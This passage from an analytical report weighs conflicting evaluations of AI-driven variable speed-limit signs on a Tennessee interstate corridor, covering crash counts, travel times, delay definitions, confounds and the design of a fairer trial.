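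Secondary crashes, which happen in the queue or confusion after an earlier crash, should be the easiest for the signs to prevent. Zhang and colleagues report that these crashes fell by half, from 7.2 to 3.6 a month. Gu and Han identified secondary crashes differently, as those that happened within two miles of an earlier crash and before crews had cleared it.

| July to June | Control | Secondary crashes | Share of all crashes |
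|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | No signs | 116 | 7.72% |
| 2022–23 | No signs | 97 | 6.61% |
| 2023–24 | Rules, then learned policy from March | 78 | 5.19% |
| 2024–25 | Learned policy | 96 | 6.22% |

There were 18.3% fewer secondary crashes in the two years with signs than in the two years without, although the report's text gives 13.8%. But the first full year under the learned policy had almost as many secondary crashes as the last year without signs. The report's summary also cites a fall in the share of secondary crashes from 7.72% to 6.61%, and both figures predate the launch.

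### More traffic, slower rush hours

The U.S. Department of Transportation also reports that traffic volume rose by 8% with hardly any change in travel times, and takes this as a sign that the corridor carries traffic better. The volume figure comes from one permanent counter, which recorded an average of 169,048 vehicles a day in 2022 and 182,078 in 2023. The signs were on for only about half of 2023, so that year's average mixes traffic from before and after the launch. Zhang and colleagues compared the year before the launch with the year after and found a rise of 6.6%.

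In the state's evaluation, the average weekday trip became 0.3 minutes longer in one direction and 1.3 minutes shorter in the other. During the months under the learned policy, the average trip was 0.7 minutes longer eastbound and 1.6 minutes longer westbound than in the same months of 2021 and 2022. Average speeds were above 60 mph, so these figures appear to cover the whole day, and the road is clear for most of it. Four extra minutes per trip during four peak hours would add only about 40 seconds to a 24-hour average.

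Gu and Han looked at peak hours separately, on a slightly shorter stretch.

| July to June | Westbound, average trip at peak | Eastbound, average trip at peak |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 26.1 min | 23.9 min |
| 2022–23 | 29.7 min | 24.7 min |
| 2023–24 | 32.5 min | 25.3 min |
| 2024–25 | 31.4 min | 25.3 min |

Congestion now starts 20 to 30 minutes earlier than before the launch and lasts 30 to 60 minutes longer. Gu and Han think the signs' cautious settings are a likely reason. That would mean the signs reduce mobility, and it would fit the simulations of MARVEL, in which they lengthened queues. But westbound trips were already getting longer before the signs came on, and traffic towards Nashville grew more than traffic in the other direction. Travel times grew more slowly after the launch, and westbound trips got shorter in the first full year under the learned policy. Gu and Han see this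 as evidence that drivers were getting used to the signs, but it could equally be the end of the rebound in commuting after the pandemic.

The two evaluations differ even on whether total delay rose. In the state's figures, reported by Castro and Barbour, delay was about 4% lower in the year after the launch than its average over the preceding two and a half years. Gu and Han found it 28 to 36% higher than in the year before the launch. The choice of baseline can't explain why the state's figure is lower. The state's baseline includes 2021, when delay was less than half its 2022 level, and a lower baseline makes the later delay look higher. The definitions of delay also differ, since the state counts it only where traffic is at least 20 mph slower than on a clear road, while Gu and Han measure it against the speed limit or the historical average speed.

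### What a before-and-after comparison cannot separate

Even a perfect count of crashes before and after the launch would reflect the combined effect of everything that changed. The signs that display speed limits also close lanes with a red X. The wider project added emergency pull-offs, longer ramps and new signal timing on parallel roads, and some of this work fell within the baseline period. The average time to clear an incident fell from 333 to 267 minutes, which by itself shortens the time in which drivers can crash into the resulting queue. Weather and enforcement also changed, and Nashville grew.

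The comparison is even weaker as a test of the learned policy. The 14% and 26% figures cover a year in which hand-written rules set the limits for nearly nine months and the learned policy set them for only the last 15 weeks. The U.S. Department of Transportation attributes the 14% to the AI system as a whole, which includes the rules. Gu and Han studied the signs without distinguishing between algorithms.

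Castro and Barbour do report crashes separately for each phase, comparing each with the average for the same dates in earlier years.

| Phase | Control | Primary crashes, earlier years | Primary crashes, this phase | Change | Change in rear-end crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 June to 17 September 2023 | Rules | 448 | 369 | −18% | −17% |
| 18 September 2023 to end of February 2024 | Rules | 827 | 822 | −1% | 0% |
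| 9 March to 31 December 2024 | Learned policy | 1,528 | 1,283 | −16% | −23% |

The fall in rear-end crashes under the learned policy is encouraging, because those are the crashes that earlier warnings should prevent. However, the same kind of rules coincided with an 18% fall in summer and almost none in winter, so season, traffic or reporting must strongly affect these numbers. The estimated cost of crashes rose by 14% under the learned policy, even though there were fewer crashes. Castro and Barbour attribute this mainly to serious injuries, but at the prices they use, three more serious-injury crashes and one fewer fatal crash would have lowered the cost by about $9 million, so something else must have raised it, such as more people being hurt in each crash.

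No one has tested a different reward on this road, so it is unknown whether the field results would have been better, worse or the same if Zhang and colleagues had trained the signs with a larger safety weight or without the mobility term. The evidence does not establish how the reward affects what the signs display, or how the display affects what drivers do. The warning test partly addresses the first, but it compares two whole algorithms, not two rewards.

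Tennessee never switched the signs off for a comparison because it didn't want to deprive drivers of them once they were working. It could have run a better test by alternating the learned policy with the old rules week by week, which would have kept the signs on and exposed both to the same seasons, roadworks and growth in traffic. The same design could compare two rewards. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploy system-wide data integration and conduct a data quality assessment* (2026) recommends central data sharing because consultants and contractors hold much of the data that independent evaluators need.

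To detect a 10% difference in crashes (at 5% significance and 80% power), each policy in such a test would have to run for long enough that about 1,500 crashes would normally occur. At 140 primary crashes a month, that is about 11 months each, or almost two years in total. If only logged crashes under active signs were counted, about 16 a month, the test would take nearly 16 years. The comparison of warnings took only 15 mornings, so engineers will keep relying on surrogate measures even where crash records exist.
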